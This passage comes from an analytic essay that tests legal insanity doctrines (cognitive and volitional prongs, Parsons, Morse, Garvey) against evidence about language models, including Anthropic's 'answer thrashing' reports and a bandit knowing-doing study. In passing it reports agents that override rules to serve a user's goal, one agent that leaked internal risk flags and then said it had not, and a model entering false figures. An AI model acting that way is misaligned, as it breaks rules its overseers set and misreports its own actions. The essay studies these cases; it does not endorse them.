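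Classification is the task that matters most to the cognitive view, but the errors there are hard to interpret. For the psychological biases, the examples were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. The correct answer was the majority judgment of three hired psychologists. Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagreed with them on 31% of these questions, but it made no errors when asked to write examples of biases, or to add a line to a post to introduce or remove one. A model that didn't know what catastrophizing was could hardly have done that. The disagreements more likely arose because some of the posts were debatable.

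In game theory the pattern was often the reverse. DeepSeek-R1, the only one of the seven models that writes out long reasoning before it answers, misclassified just 9% of the examples but failed 63% of the generation tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed all of the generation tasks. These tasks had fiddly constraints, such as requiring a game in which one player, at equilibrium, chooses a certain action with a certain probability, or a table of payoffs in which no number appears twice. An economics student who understands equilibrium well might still get that wrong without scratch paper, so failing to construct an example under such constraints is weak evidence that someone lacks the concept.

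Only a comparison with people could show how poor a sign it is, and the researchers did not make one. They say that people who understood the concepts would not fail in these ways, but they support this with examples chosen for that purpose. The LessWrong post acknowledges that the gap may be smaller in people than in models, and it probably is. The missing comparison especially weakens the legal analogy, because the law excuses people whose understanding is far below that of others. A 40% error rate would put a model far below ordinary people if their error rate were 5%, but not if it were 35%.

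### Whether GPT-4o knew that its lines did not rhyme

In the third part of the rhyme example, the researchers asked GPT-4o whether "out" rhymes with "soft", and it answered no. They say that the model seemed to recognise that its output did not rhyme, and that no person would give this combination of answers.

This is hard to explain on the cognitive view. GPT-4o could state the rule and tell that this pair of words broke it, the two abilities that the shop clerk in the earlier example was supposed to lack. But it failed to write a word that complied.

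A defender of the view can reply that the legal tests concern what the defendant knew at the time of the act. A man who wakes up and sees that it was not a loaf has learned something since then. GPT-4o gave the right verdict when a question put the two words side by side, but nobody has shown that its computation drew the same distinction while it was filling the gap. This reply is fair, but it concedes that the model has the concept of rhyme and, for some reason, did not use it.

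Mancoridis and colleagues ran a larger version of this test to find out whether models have mistaken but consistent ideas or conflicting ones. They asked nine models, the original seven plus OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, to write five true and five false examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed the model its own example and asked whether it was a true one. The models contradicted their original classification about 11% of the time. The researchers doubled this rate to get an "incoherence" score of 0.22. Scores ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o. On game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04, slightly worse than a coin toss.

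The researchers take this as evidence that models hold conflicting notions of a single concept. But a contradiction does not show whether the model erred in writing the example or in classifying it. If a model writes a bad slant rhyme and then correctly rejects it, the failure is the same as in the case of "soft", and the classification is correct. Only a contradiction in which the model rejects a good slant rhyme it wrote supports the cognitive view, because there the classification failed. The incoherence score adds the two kinds together.

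Their other automated test has a similar weakness. When a model correctly answered a question from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, they had it write and answer five related questions. The model then graded its own answers, along with versions containing a deliberate subtle error. The grades were wrong about 31% of the time, or 0.62 after doubling. They call this a lower bound because a lenient grader would miss some errors. But some wrong answers may come from bad arithmetic or a forgotten fact rather than from misunderstanding the concept, so the figure may not be a lower bound on misunderstanding.

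The two tests also rank the models differently. The model that contradicted itself least, o3-mini, scored 0.66 on self-grading, which is worse than GPT-4o's 0.46. If both tests measured how well a model grasps its concepts, one would expect their rankings to be similar.

### Evidence from newer models

All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of the study on models from 2026. Several related studies have tested newer models, with mixed results.

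Some of them suggest that the gap persists. *KLEAR* (2026), a set of Korean-language tests, gave models the knowledge that each question required. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still made 22 errors on one group of application questions, and GPT-6.1 Sol made 12. Adding statements about how to apply the knowledge corrected 15 of Claude's errors but also made five of its right answers wrong. For GPT-6.1 Sol, it corrected eight errors and made two right answers wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. These numbers are small, but they come from recent models that had been given the relevant facts.

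Models show larger gaps on questions about what other people know. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compared explicit questions about a character's mind with applied questions about how she would behave or whether her behaviour was reasonable. An explicit question might be whether a shopper knows that a sealed packet is empty, and an applied one whether she will pay for it. On one benchmark, models did between 21 and 72 percentage points worse on the applied questions. Help in the prompt or further training recovered some of the loss. Recovery through a prompt suggests that the model already had the knowledge but was not using it, whereas further training may have added it.

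*A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) found the opposite. It sorted its questions into recall, conceptual and applied. In one high-school physical science topic, models got about 93% right on all three types. In another, they scored 99% on recall and 93% on application, a small gap. At least in school science, models that can state a principle can usually apply it too.

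*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) is a bigger problem for the cognitive view, because it suggests that strong models can recognize instances of a rule but are worse at producing them, which is the reverse of what the view requires. The paper compared how well models judge whether an item is acceptable with how well they list all the acceptable items. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and a Claude Opus model scored between 0.93 and 0.96 on judging in one kind of task, but GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower on producing and Opus 0.08 lower. Both models still had a large gap on code. Letting models reason first closed the gap where they could execute the rule step by step.

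In one exception, recognition itself failed. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) gave models definitions with an essential part removed. One described a standby component that takes over when a failure occurs, but left out that the failure must be in the primary component. GPT-5.2 accepted it, even though it had put the missing part back when paraphrasing the definition in its reasoning. The information it needed was there but had no effect on the verdict. Claude Opus 4.6 did the same with a definition of how a computer loads pages into memory. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one model without reasoning had rejected.

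A defender of the cognitive view could cite this as an excellent example of using words without understanding them. Another, more ordinary explanation is that the model makes the same mistake as a human editor who knows the definition so well that they read the missing phrase into the sentence. Van Duijn and colleagues make a related point about people who overlook typos in predictable text.

### Judging a rule by its letter and its purpose

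If models did not know their rules, they would be bad at judging whether someone has broken one. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) tests this on 13 models in five experiments, and its results are the best evidence against the cognitive view.

The study used short stories about everyday rules. In one, a restaurant bans dogs to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers. A customer with an unruly dog breaks both the letter of the rule and its purpose. A blind man with a quiet guide dog breaks only the letter, and a customer with a squawking parrot breaks only the purpose. Someone who comes to lunch with a friend breaks neither. The other rules concerned vehicles in a park, shoes indoors and shooting wild animals. In the first experiment, 115 people and four models rated how far they agreed that the person had broken the rule.

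Both the letter and the purpose affected people's ratings and every model's. The models could not have done this just by remembering published results, because half of the stories were written after the models' training data ended. People gave the letter slightly less weight in these new stories than in the old ones, and all four models shifted in the same direction. The researchers had neither designed nor predicted this difference between the old and new stories.

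A second experiment used four smaller and more recent models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, and varied the instructions and the direction of the rating scale. Across these variations, the median correlation between the models' average ratings and people's was about 0.91, and the lowest was 0.775. A later experiment varied the amount of reasoning in five reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and found no detectable difference for three of them. Nunes and colleagues conclude that models apply such rules fluently, without having to work through a chain of inferences.

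Their experiments on time pressure gave less clear results. People rely more on a rule's purpose when they have to answer within four seconds, and more on its letter when they have to wait 15 seconds. Telling a model about a time limit does not change how long it computes, since each answer was a single token. A model that has mastered the concept should therefore give the same answers when told about the limit, while one that copies human data should show the human shift. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 did not change their answers. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro did, though their shifts only partly resembled the human one. All four of the smaller models also shifted, two of them in the same direction as people, so memorisation may still explain some of what small models do.

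These results rule out the general claim that models have only the words of a rule. In simple cases, models can tell which acts break a rule, including acts that its words do not cover. But the results don't refute the Potemkin study. Most people understand a ban on dogs, but few could construct a game with a prescribed equilibrium, and a model may know the first kind of rule but not the second. An average over many ratings can also hide individual blunders.

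However, each model in these experiments only rated a stranger's conduct in a story by giving a number, and had no rule of its own to follow. The results therefore refute the view's claim about classification, at least for everyday rules, but they do not show why a model breaks such a rule itself.

### Acts that the model classifies correctly

The cognitive view has the most trouble with cases in which a model has already classified the act and does it anyway. The agent that handled a refund wrote that the customer must not see internal risk flags and then sent them to her. OLMo classified an honest figure as the right one to enter but often entered a false one when cast as the employee. Anthropic has also reported "answer thrashing", in which a model oscillates between the answer it has worked out and another that it keeps writing. An inability to tell what the rule covered cannot explain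 these cases.

This view could be defended by arguing that the model's recognition lapses, as it may have done in the refund case. The cognitive prong could cover a lapse, since it concerns knowledge at the time of the act. If lapses are the cause, a reminder immediately before the act should prevent most violations. The argument becomes less convincing the closer the recognition comes to the act, and it does little to explain a model that writes the wrong answer, remarks that it is wrong, and writes it again.

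A bolder defence holds that a model which says its act would break the rule is still only reciting. Sentences such as "this would breach the policy" are common in the text that models learn from, so a model might write one as easily as it states a rule. GPT-5.2 ignored a phrase in its own reasoning when it judged the standby component, which makes this somewhat plausible. But if neither stating the rule nor classifying the act proves knowledge, only compliance can. No model could then break a rule it knew, so by definition none could meet the volitional prong. Criminal law could not work with such a standard, because most of the people it punishes knew that what they were doing was wrong. The word "appreciate" offers a middle course, but whether it helps depends on what one accepts as evidence of knowledge.

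To keep the view testable, its defenders need evidence of knowledge that does not depend on what the model says or whether it complies. The probes that Wang, Xiong and Shu trained to distinguish proper from improper sharing could provide this evidence, but they would have to work on the model's activations while it is disclosing the information. If those activations did not encode the distinction, that would be the best evidence so far for the cognitive view. If they did encode it and the model disclosed the information anyway, defenders of the view would have to concede that case.

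## The view that the model knows the rule and cannot control its output

Jonathan Keal apologised to his father during the attack but continued it. According to the volitional view, a language model can fail in a comparable way. It works out and states the right output, but something other than that conclusion determines what it writes.

The volitional view needs cases in which the model plainly had the relevant knowledge but it made no difference to the output. It does not have to explain every broken rule. An assistant that overlooks an address in a courier's note, for example, has failed to recognise what it is sending, which the cognitive view can explain adequately. Answer thrashing is the best candidate for the volitional view because the evidence includes the model's internal activations as well as its words.

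### The triangle problem

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a safety and capability report released with the model in February, includes excerpts from one such case. During training, the model had to find the area S of a triangle and reached the equation −½S = −12. Multiplying both sides by −2 gives S = 24, but the model wrote S = 48 with a tick beside it. It then multiplied correctly, wrote that S was 24, and still gave 48 square centimetres as its final answer.

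The model flagged the mistake but kept repeating it. It wrote that it kept writing 48 by accident, gave the answer as 48 again, corrected this to 24, and then wrote in capital letters that it had just typed 48 again. It suggested that a demon had possessed it and that it should accept 48 and move on. Shortly before the end, it wrote that it would type 48 in its response and attributed this to possessed fingers. The response itself showed the multiplication correctly and stated that S = 24, but gave the area in the final box as 48.

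In the Potemkin study, GPT-4o rejected its bad rhyme only when a later question put the two words side by side. Opus 4.6 stated the right answer and called the wrong one wrong just before and just after writing the wrong one, all within a single run. Opus 4.6's behavior is hard to explain as a lapse of recognition, because the text it was working from contained many reminders.

### Where the 48 came from

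The wrong answer came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, software scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The stored label for this problem was wrong, so 48 scored higher than the correct answer, 24. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with faulty labels, and suggests that training had set up a conflict between an answer the model had internalised and its correct reasoning at the time.

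The company checked this explanation with two tools. The first, an attribution graph, estimates which features inside a model contributed to a particular output. A feature is a recurring pattern of activation, which researchers label according to when it appears and which tokens it makes more likely. The graph traced the written "48" to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was processing the problem statement. The second tool, an activation oracle, is a language model that describes another model's activations in words. When applied to the activations at one token in the problem statement, it described a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48.

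These findings suggest how the loop works. Where an answer belongs, the model's written derivation makes 24 more likely as the next token, and the memorised association makes 48 more likely. If the association is stronger, the model writes 48. It cannot delete the token, so it comments on the error and continues until it reaches another point where an answer belongs. The problem statement is still in its input, so the association is presumably still active and the error is no less likely than before. If the model writes that it will answer 24, that adds a sentence to the input but does not weaken the association.

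### How often models thrash

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that the company offered only to selected partners in April, reports the same behaviour. It estimates that thrashing occurred in roughly 0.01% of training transcripts, about 70% less often than in the training of Opus 4.6, which would put the older model at roughly 0.03%. In most cases Mythos Preview recovered and gave the right output in the user-facing text. Occasionally it gave up and returned an empty result, such as a list with no items. Anthropic does not expect the behaviour at any appreciable rate in ordinary use.

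The insanity defence has always dealt with rare conditions, so the condition's rarity is no reason to doubt that it exists, but it does limit what thrashing can explain. In tests of agents, ordinary rule-breaking is common and looks different. The agents in *Unfinished-Bench* usually gave the user's goal as a reason for overriding the rule, and the agent that sent the risk flags reported afterwards that it had not revealed them. A thrashing model disowns its output while producing it, which none of these agents did. Extending the volitional reading from the triangle to these cases would require separate evidence that something overrode the agent's conclusion.

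Indecision is easy to mistake for thrashing. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for a newer model, Claude Opus 5, tracks "sustained uncertainty" during training, which it defines as committing to an answer and then changing it at least ten times. The rate never exceeded 4% for Opus 5, but it had exceeded 10% early in the training of its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's example, Opus 5 found two defensible answers to a probability problem, 1/3 and 2/5, and changed its answer 30 times. It had not settled on a conclusion that its output could contradict, and no insanity test excuses indecision. Because a count of reversals includes both indecision and thrashing, the 4% is not an estimate of how often Opus 5 thrashed.

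### Panic, frustration and the model's own account

Anthropic also found features related to emotion in the thrashing transcripts of Opus 4.6. One represents panic and anxiety, and another represents self-deprecating admissions of error, usually about misspeaking or mistyping. A frustration feature was active in some episodes. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic averaged the model's activations over 40 examples of thrashing. Representations of "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high while it thrashed, and returned to normal when it recovered. Representations of "safe", "content" and "calm" fell, stayed low and returned to normal at the same points.

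Even leaving aside whether the model feels anything, this is weak evidence that it lost control. The panic feature was active in about 0.5% of Opus 4.6's reinforcement learning episodes, perhaps fifteen times the rate of thrashing, and it often appeared in long reasoning that expressed no distress. The frustration feature also appeared when Opus 4.6 was stuck on a hard integral and kept deriving that I equals I, though nothing was overriding its reasoning. In Mythos Preview, a representation of "frustrated" peaked early in a run in which the model needed a working software tool but got no output from it through 847 attempts.

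The timing also counts against emotion as the cause. On average, the negative representations rose when the wrong answer appeared, which suggests they were a reaction to the error. Even if strong emotion were the cause, it would not have been a defence under *Parsons*, where Somerville excluded overwhelming passion in an otherwise sound mind.

The model's own description of thrashing closely fits the volitional prong. Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic interviewed three instances of it about its welfare. One described thrashing as "knowing what's right, being unable to act on it", while being pulled by a force one cannot control. It added that something external to its reasoning was overriding its computation, and that this would be a candidate for a bad experience if it had experiences at all.

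This answer is weak evidence. The interviewed instance was a separate run with no memory of the triangle, so it was interpreting the phenomenon rather than recalling it. The interviewers had also shown drafts of the system card to some of the instances, though it is unclear from the card which instance gave this answer. An earlier Claude model claimed to have done a calculation, but its activations showed no trace of it. The transcript and the "say 48" feature together are better evidence, since neither depends on the model's ability to explain itself.

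### Agents that compute the right button and press another

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found a much more frequent gap between knowledge and action that does not depend on a faulty label. Their task was a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem named after slot machines. The model chooses from a row of coloured buttons, each of which gives a random reward around its own fixed average. The model does not know these averages and has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can. It may miss a better button if it settles early on one that has given high rewards, but it wastes presses on bad buttons if it keeps trying new ones.

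The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, balances these risks by giving a bonus to buttons that the player knows little about. In the version that the model wrote out, the value of a button is

> U = m + √(2 ln t / n)

where m is the button's average reward so far, n is how often the player has pressed it, and t is the total number of presses. The player presses the button with the highest U. Suppose that after ten presses red has an average of 0.6 from eight presses and blue has an average of 0.4 from two. Red's value is 0.6 + 0.76 = 1.36, and blue's is 0.4 + 1.52 = 1.92. The rule picks blue, although red has paid better, because two presses say little about blue. A button that nobody has pressed has n = 0 and an infinite value, so the rule tries every button before it repeats any.

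Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, to write down the rule, compute the values and act on them. Across 64 games, they counted the model's reasoning as correct if the button with the highest computed value really had the highest value. They found that 87% of the reasoning was correct. But when it was correct, the model still made the "greedy" choice 64% of the time, pressing the best of the buttons it had already tried when the rule required another.

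Those figures come from the paper's introduction and differ slightly from those elsewhere in the paper. In the results section, the greedy share is 58% and the share for the right button is 21%. In an appendix, the share of correct reasoning is 89%. The 58% may be a share of all presses, since the figures in that row of the results are meant to add up to 87%. In that case, greedy presses would make up about two thirds of those that followed correct reasoning. On any of these readings, the model pressed the wrong button more often than the right one after working out the values correctly.

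The definitions also imply that a greedy error can happen only while some button remains untried. Once a player has tried every button, the best of the tried buttons is the best of all, and Schmied and colleagues count pressing it as correct. In each greedy error, the model chose a familiar button that had given a reward over an untried one, to which UCB assigns infinite value. When the researchers made the model try every button at the start, it performed nearly as well as UCB. This seems to support the volitional view, because the model did well once it no longer had to choose between a known reward and an unknown one.

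The sample response in the paper makes that reading much less convincing. Gemma had pressed only the blue and green buttons. It computed values of 1.17 for blue and 1.47 for green, and wrote that the other buttons had infinite values and that it would explore them later. It then wrote that green had the highest value, and pressed green. Its button press therefore followed from its stated conclusion, and the error was in drawing that conclusion from correct values.

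The 87% figure measures how often the model's values pointed to the right button, whether or not the model said which one. It is unclear how many of the greedy presses followed an explicit conclusion in favour of the greedy button, but the researchers chose this response to illustrate the gap. Of the four steps between stating a rule and following it, Gemma seems to have failed at judging what the rule required. A pull towards familiar rewards may have distorted that judgment, which would make the cause motivational. But the model still did what it had concluded it should do, so it is a poor match for a defendant who acts against his own judgment.

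### What training changed

Schmied and colleagues then tried to correct the behaviour with reinforcement learning. They had two smaller versions of Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, write out their reasoning as they played, and rewarded the reasoning and presses that earned more. After 30,000 updates, both versions lost less reward relative to the best possible play. The 2-billion-parameter model tried about 12% more of the buttons, after a dip early in training. A bonus of one point for pressing each untried button raised the share it tried from 50% to 70%.

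Training also weakened a cruder habit called frequency bias. The smallest model tended to press whichever button appeared most often in the game's history, regardless of the reward it had given. When the history contained few repetitions, training cut the share of such presses from 70% to 35%, but the share stayed high after many repetitions. A similar habit could make thrashing worse, since each 48 a model writes makes 48 more common in its history. This is speculative, because the largest Gemma model showed little of this bias even before training. It pressed the most frequent button 14% of the time, compared with 96% for the smallest model.

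The researchers claim that training narrowed the knowing-doing gap, the difference between how often a model has the right answer and how often it acts on it, but their evidence is indirect. They measured the gap on the 27-billion-parameter model and ran the bandit training on the two smaller ones, where they report improvements in reward and exploration. These improvements do not show that a model with the right values acted on them more often, because the training may also have improved its values or its reasoning. All three models are small by current standards, and the researchers say that larger ones need study.

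The training result is consistent with both the volitional view and its rivals. If rewards changed the model's behaviour when writing out the rule had not, the model may have had trouble controlling its output. But it may only have lacked a skill, since practice also improves people who lack one.

### Whether thrashing meets the conditions in Parsons

Neither Anthropic nor Schmied and colleagues applied an insanity test to a model. Somerville's rule in *Parsons* is the natural one to try. It requires that disease destroyed the power to avoid the act and that the act was "solely" the product of the disease.

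The nearest equivalent to a disease in Opus 4.6 is the lasting association that the faulty label left in it. This is a reasonable candidate because there is evidence for it apart from the failure it is supposed to explain. The wrong label is on record, and the "say 48" feature was active before the model wrote anything. The triangle case would therefore also fall outside the Model Penal Code's exclusion of abnormalities that show only in repeated misconduct. The greedy agents probably would not, because the main evidence that something was wrong with Gemma's control is that it kept pressing familiar buttons.

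Talk of an impulse also presupposes an agent that the impulse overpowers, and it is unclear which part of a model that would be. If the agent is the whole network, then the association with 48 belongs to it as much as the ability to multiply by −2, since training produced both. But a human disease is also part of the person who has it, and under *Parsons* the question is whether the force leaves any room for choice. The association with 48 was in place before the model had reasoned about the problem, and it persisted through the derivation, the checking and the stated intention to write 24. That seems enough to distinguish it from the rest of what the model was doing. The preference for familiar buttons is harder to distinguish in this way because nothing in Gemma's response opposed it.

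"Destroyed" is too strong for what happened to Opus 4.6, which wrote 24 as the answer several times in its reasoning, and Mythos Preview usually recovered. A strictly irresistible impulse is also unlikely in a language model, because the software picks tokens partly at random. Unless the chance of 24 is zero, the model could write it on any attempt. If the chance of writing 48 were 90% each time, and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would include at least one 24 about 65% of the time. Yet it would be odd to say that such a model controlled its answer. The Model Penal Code's test of "substantial capacity" to conform suits this case better, and it also fits a pull that was present from the start.

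At the end of the transcript, the model proposed to accept 48 and then announced that it would type it. The announcement is weak evidence that the model had a choice. A prosecutor would argue that this looks like giving in, and that people who give in to temptation are usually to blame. But giving up after many failed attempts doesn't show that another attempt would have succeeded, and the association that produced the other 48s may also have produced this one.

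The test requires that the act be "solely" the product of the disease, which remains unproven here. An attribution graph shows that the "say 48" feature contributed to the answer, but not that the model would have written 24 without it. Researchers could test this by suppressing the feature and running the problem again. Anthropic reports tracing the answer to the feature but does not report suppressing it.

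Thrashing therefore comes close to what *Parsons* describes, and even closer to the volitional prong of the Model Penal Code. The same evidence would not support an insanity defence in England, where the Court of Appeal refused to extend the defence in *Keal*.

### Whether the memorised answer is a rival belief

The volitional reading assumes that Opus 4.6 knew the answer was 24. Anthropic's explanation that the model had memorised an incorrect answer casts doubt on this, because a memorised answer sounds like something one believes. On this objection, the model held two conflicting beliefs about the area, one from its derivation and one from its training, and the second prevailed. Its output then expressed a mistaken belief, so the failure was cognitive, and Cardozo's deluded mother would be a closer comparison than Keal.

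The details give this objection some support. The first 48 in the transcript is the solution to the equation, marked with a tick, so the memorised number got into the working as well as the final answer. The activation oracle's description, that the standard answer is 48, has the form of a belief about the problem. A student who remembered 48 from an answer key might reasonably wonder whether her own derivation was wrong.

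But that student would look for the error. Someone who believes a claim normally uses it as a reason, defends it, or is at least puzzled by contrary evidence. In the published excerpts, Opus 4.6 did none of this after the first few lines. It gave no grounds for 48 and called it an accident, and its final working still led to 24. The feature in the attribution graph is also narrower than a belief, since "say 48" describes a tendency to produce a token. The oracle's sentence sounds more like a belief, but the oracle is a language model that describes activations in English, and English descriptions of a memorised answer tend to be phrased as claims.

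The evidence from Mythos Preview strengthens this reply. Anthropic first attributed thrashing to incorrect labels, but later found it in other situations, including on variable names in computer code, which are labels that programmers choose, such as "total" or "count". A model that means to write one name and keeps writing another need not have any false belief about the program. Anthropic concluded that memorising sequences in general, not only answers, can cause thrashing. A typist's hands may similarly complete a familiar word when she wants an unfamiliar one, but her second attempt usually succeeds.

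Even so, the triangle case may have involved a rival belief, since different episodes may have different causes. To test this, a researcher could wait until the model had derived 24 and then ask for the triangle's height on a base of 6 cm, which is 8 cm if the area is 24 and 16 cm if it is 48. If the model answered 8 but still wrote 48 whenever it had to state the area, the memorised answer would look like a habit of output, as the volitional view claims. If it answered 16, it would be reasoning from 48 as it would from a belief.

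An answer of 16 would not settle the case entirely in favor of the cognitive view. A belief that persists after the model has written out and accepted a two-line disproof is more like a delusion than an ordinary mistake, and the asylum doctors Somerville relied on had described their patients' delusions as uncontrollable.

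## The view that both prongs measure one capacity, held in degrees

On one view, both prongs measure a single capacity to respond to reasons, which people have to different degrees. A man with a fixed delusion, for example, believes something false and cannot stop believing it. It is hard to say whether he lacks knowledge or control, and if the view is right, perhaps nobody has to choose.

Those who hold this view disagree about how much of the volitional prong to keep. The law professor Stephen Morse, in *Causation, Compulsion, and Involuntariness* (1994), argued that nearly every case of supposed lost control is a defect of rationality, which a cognitive test can already cover. Brink and Nelkin (2013), in *Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility*, treat recognising a reason and acting on it as equally important parts of the capacity, either of which can fail. If a model works out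 the right answer and then writes another, Morse's view implies that there should be a fault somewhere in its reasoning, while Brink and Nelkin's allows that the reasoning could be sound but have no effect on the output.

They were all writing about people. In *Internal and External Challenges to Culpability*, Morse denies that machines can do wrong, even when they cause harm, so he would probably reject applying his argument to a language model.

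### Morse's case against a control test

Supporters of a separate control test argue that some defendants reason too well to qualify under a cognitive test but still cannot control what they do, and so deserve an excuse or a lighter sentence. Morse (2009) sets out this argument in *Against Control Tests for Criminal Responsibility* and rejects it. He accepts that some people find self-control harder than others do, but he denies that the law currently needs a separate test for them. He says several "false starts" have made the need look greater than it is.

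Behaviour can be uncontrolled and still be action. When a doctor taps a patient's knee, the leg moves whatever the patient intends, but a compulsive hand-washer walks to the sink and turns on the tap to relieve a mounting dread. Morse argues that the hand-washer acts on purpose and for an intelligible reason. His will is not broken, because whatever in the mind turns desires into movements works as well for his strange desire as for an ordinary one.

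A symptom need not be uncontrollable. A tremor and a bout of hand-washing may both be symptoms of disease, but only the tremor continues regardless of what the patient decides. Calling conduct a symptom explains where it came from but doesn't settle whether the person could have held back.

Morse also argues that a cause is not an excuse, though people tend to assume it is. He imagines a writer who turns on her desk lamp because the room is getting dark. The darkness caused her act, but nobody would say it compelled her. Every act has causes, so if causes excused, nobody would be responsible for anything. He similarly dismisses the debate about free will, because determinism, if true, is true of everyone and so cannot separate the sane from the insane.

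These arguments remove some bad reasons for a control test, but they do not show that lost control is a defect of rationality. To show that, Morse turns to duress. Suppose a gunman threatens to kill you unless you kill someone else. You might calmly decide to obey, and nothing would be wrong with your will. Morse thinks you may still deserve an excuse because you had no reasonable alternative, though most American states allow none for homicide. If the gunman threatens only to break your arm, you have no excuse for killing, however frightened you are.

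Morse then treats an inner urge as the same kind of threat, since resisting it would bring misery. If the hand-washer leaves to wash while his wife is telling him something important, she might forgive him. If she is choking, the urge may be just as strong, but we expect him to stay and bear it. If someone wants to do harm so badly that resisting would be unbearable, Morse concludes that the desire itself must be irrational, and that irrationality is what excuses him. He admits that this step may be "malignantly circular reasoning", and that pure cases of inner compulsion may exist, though he thinks they are extremely rare.

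Morse's examples are more persuasive than that last step. Richard Rogers, who defended volitional tests, had applied the label "volitional" to a severely depressed mother who tried to kill herself and her children to end their suffering. Morse points out that she could not tell her children's suffering from her own and wrongly believed that her situation was hopeless. Rogers gave the same label to a patient with delusions of persecution. But a paranoid man who strikes first is no more driven than a police officer who shoots in real self-defence. Both want to live, and only the paranoid man is mistaken about the danger. These cases show that clinicians call too many things volitional, but not that nothing volitional is left once the mistakes are removed.

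Some of the evidence on language models fits this pattern well. Gemma's preference for familiar buttons looked like a loss of control, but its sample response contained a defect of reasoning. The agents in *Unfinished-Bench* usually gave the user's goal as their reason for overriding a rule, so it is natural to ask whether that was a good reason.

The triangle problem does not fit the case of the hand-washer, who acts on purpose because washing relieves his dread. Claude Opus 4.6 gave no grounds for writing 48 and called it an accident. An output with no apparent purpose is closer to a knee jerk, which Morse excuses separately because the person has not acted at all. The comparison is still loose, because a knee jerk bypasses the patient's reasoning, while the same network that wrote 48 also worked out 24.

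### The reply from defenders of a control test

Garvey's *Agency and Insanity* (2018) collects the best reply to Morse in a footnote. Morse sometimes describes rationality as the capacity to grasp good reasons and be guided by them. Michael Corrado, who defends a purely volitional insanity defence, answers that grasping a reason is part of rationality, but that "the capacity to be guided by reasons is a control notion". Michael Moore, another legal theorist, makes much the same objection. If they are right, rationality defined this way still includes the volitional prong it was meant to replace.

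Garvey suggests that Morse probably means the narrower claim that nobody can be guided by a reason he cannot grasp. That claim is true, and reading Morse this way makes him consistent. But it does not address the defendant for whom the volitional prong exists, who grasps the reason and is still not guided by it.

Morse could answer that failing to act on a reason one has grasped is itself irrational, and philosophers often describe weakness of will this way. But "rationality" would then include self-control by definition, and a legislature that adopted this definition would be keeping the volitional prong under another name. The cognitive view had a similar problem when its bolder defenders counted only compliance as proof of knowledge.

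The defenders of a control test therefore seem to win the conceptual argument. Morse may still be right that pure cases are rare, but he concedes that rarity alone doesn't justify denying an excuse. His remaining objection is that nobody can measure the strength of an urge, which makes the incapacity hard to prove but doesn't show that it is unreal.

His claim about rarity also depends on how desire affects people. An overwhelming desire usually distorts a person's judgment too, so a clinician who looks for irrationality will find some. A language model need not work this way. Opus 4.6 wrote out a correct derivation beside the wrong answer, and a model's reasoning may be less distorted when its output is wrong than a person's usually is.

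### Garvey's theory of lost agency

Garvey, a law professor at Cornell, thinks both prongs miss what is special about insanity. He considers any test bad if it would not find Daniel M'Naghten insane.

The traditional tests depend on incapacity, which Garvey defines by imagining slightly different circumstances. M'Naghten was able to know that shooting was a crime if he would have understood a magistrate who appeared in the street and told him so. He was able to control himself if he would have turned back when a gallows appeared and he believed that firing would get him hanged on it immediately. Garvey thinks he would probably have done both, so a strict version of either prong would have led to his execution.

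Scholars have also proposed tests based on irrationality, which no legislature has enacted. Under Moore's version, a person is insane if his mind is so disordered that we can no longer make sense of him as a moral agent. Garvey objects that M'Naghten was too coherent to qualify, since he made a plan and carried it out. If he did qualify, he would also have an excuse for stealing a bowler hat for reasons unrelated to his delusions.

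The other version, which Garvey tentatively attributes to Morse, excuses a crime based on a delusion if the act would have been lawful had the delusion been true. In 1800 James Hadfield tried to kill George III because he believed that his own execution would bring about the Second Coming. A court applying this test would have to decide whether the law allows a man to kill the king to bring back Christ. Garvey reasonably calls that question a little crazy, and Somerville had objected to Tindal's answer about delusions on similar grounds.

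Garvey's own theory is based on a lost sense of authorship. When you move your hand, you normally feel both that the hand is yours and that you are moving it. People with a rare condition called anarchic hand syndrome keep the first feeling and lose the second. Garvey proposes that insanity does something similar to a person's conduct as a whole. He cites a typist with schizophrenia who said that her fingers picked up a pen but that she did not control them, and who described herself as a puppet on cosmic strings. On his account, she would have an excuse for a crime committed in that state because she was not its author. He groups insanity with hypnosis and sleepwalking, as in the case of Ken Parks, a Canadian whom a jury acquitted after he apparently drove fourteen miles in his sleep and killed his mother-in-law.

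Garvey distinguishes his theory from a control test. A defendant who pleads "I couldn't control myself" claims that he could not have chosen otherwise, while one who pleads "I wasn't in control" claims that he did not experience himself as choosing. The theory is therefore a rival to the single-capacity view. Garvey speaks metaphorically of an "alien self" that takes over and can plan a crime, lock the doors and look out for the police. Such a person responds to reasons quite well but would still have an excuse.

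Keal's shout that it was the devil and not him fits this theory better than either prong, and so does the wording of Opus 4.6's remark about possessed fingers. But the theory concerns what a person experiences, and people often joke in writing that their fingers have a mind of their own. A model trained on such text could produce the remark without experiencing anything.

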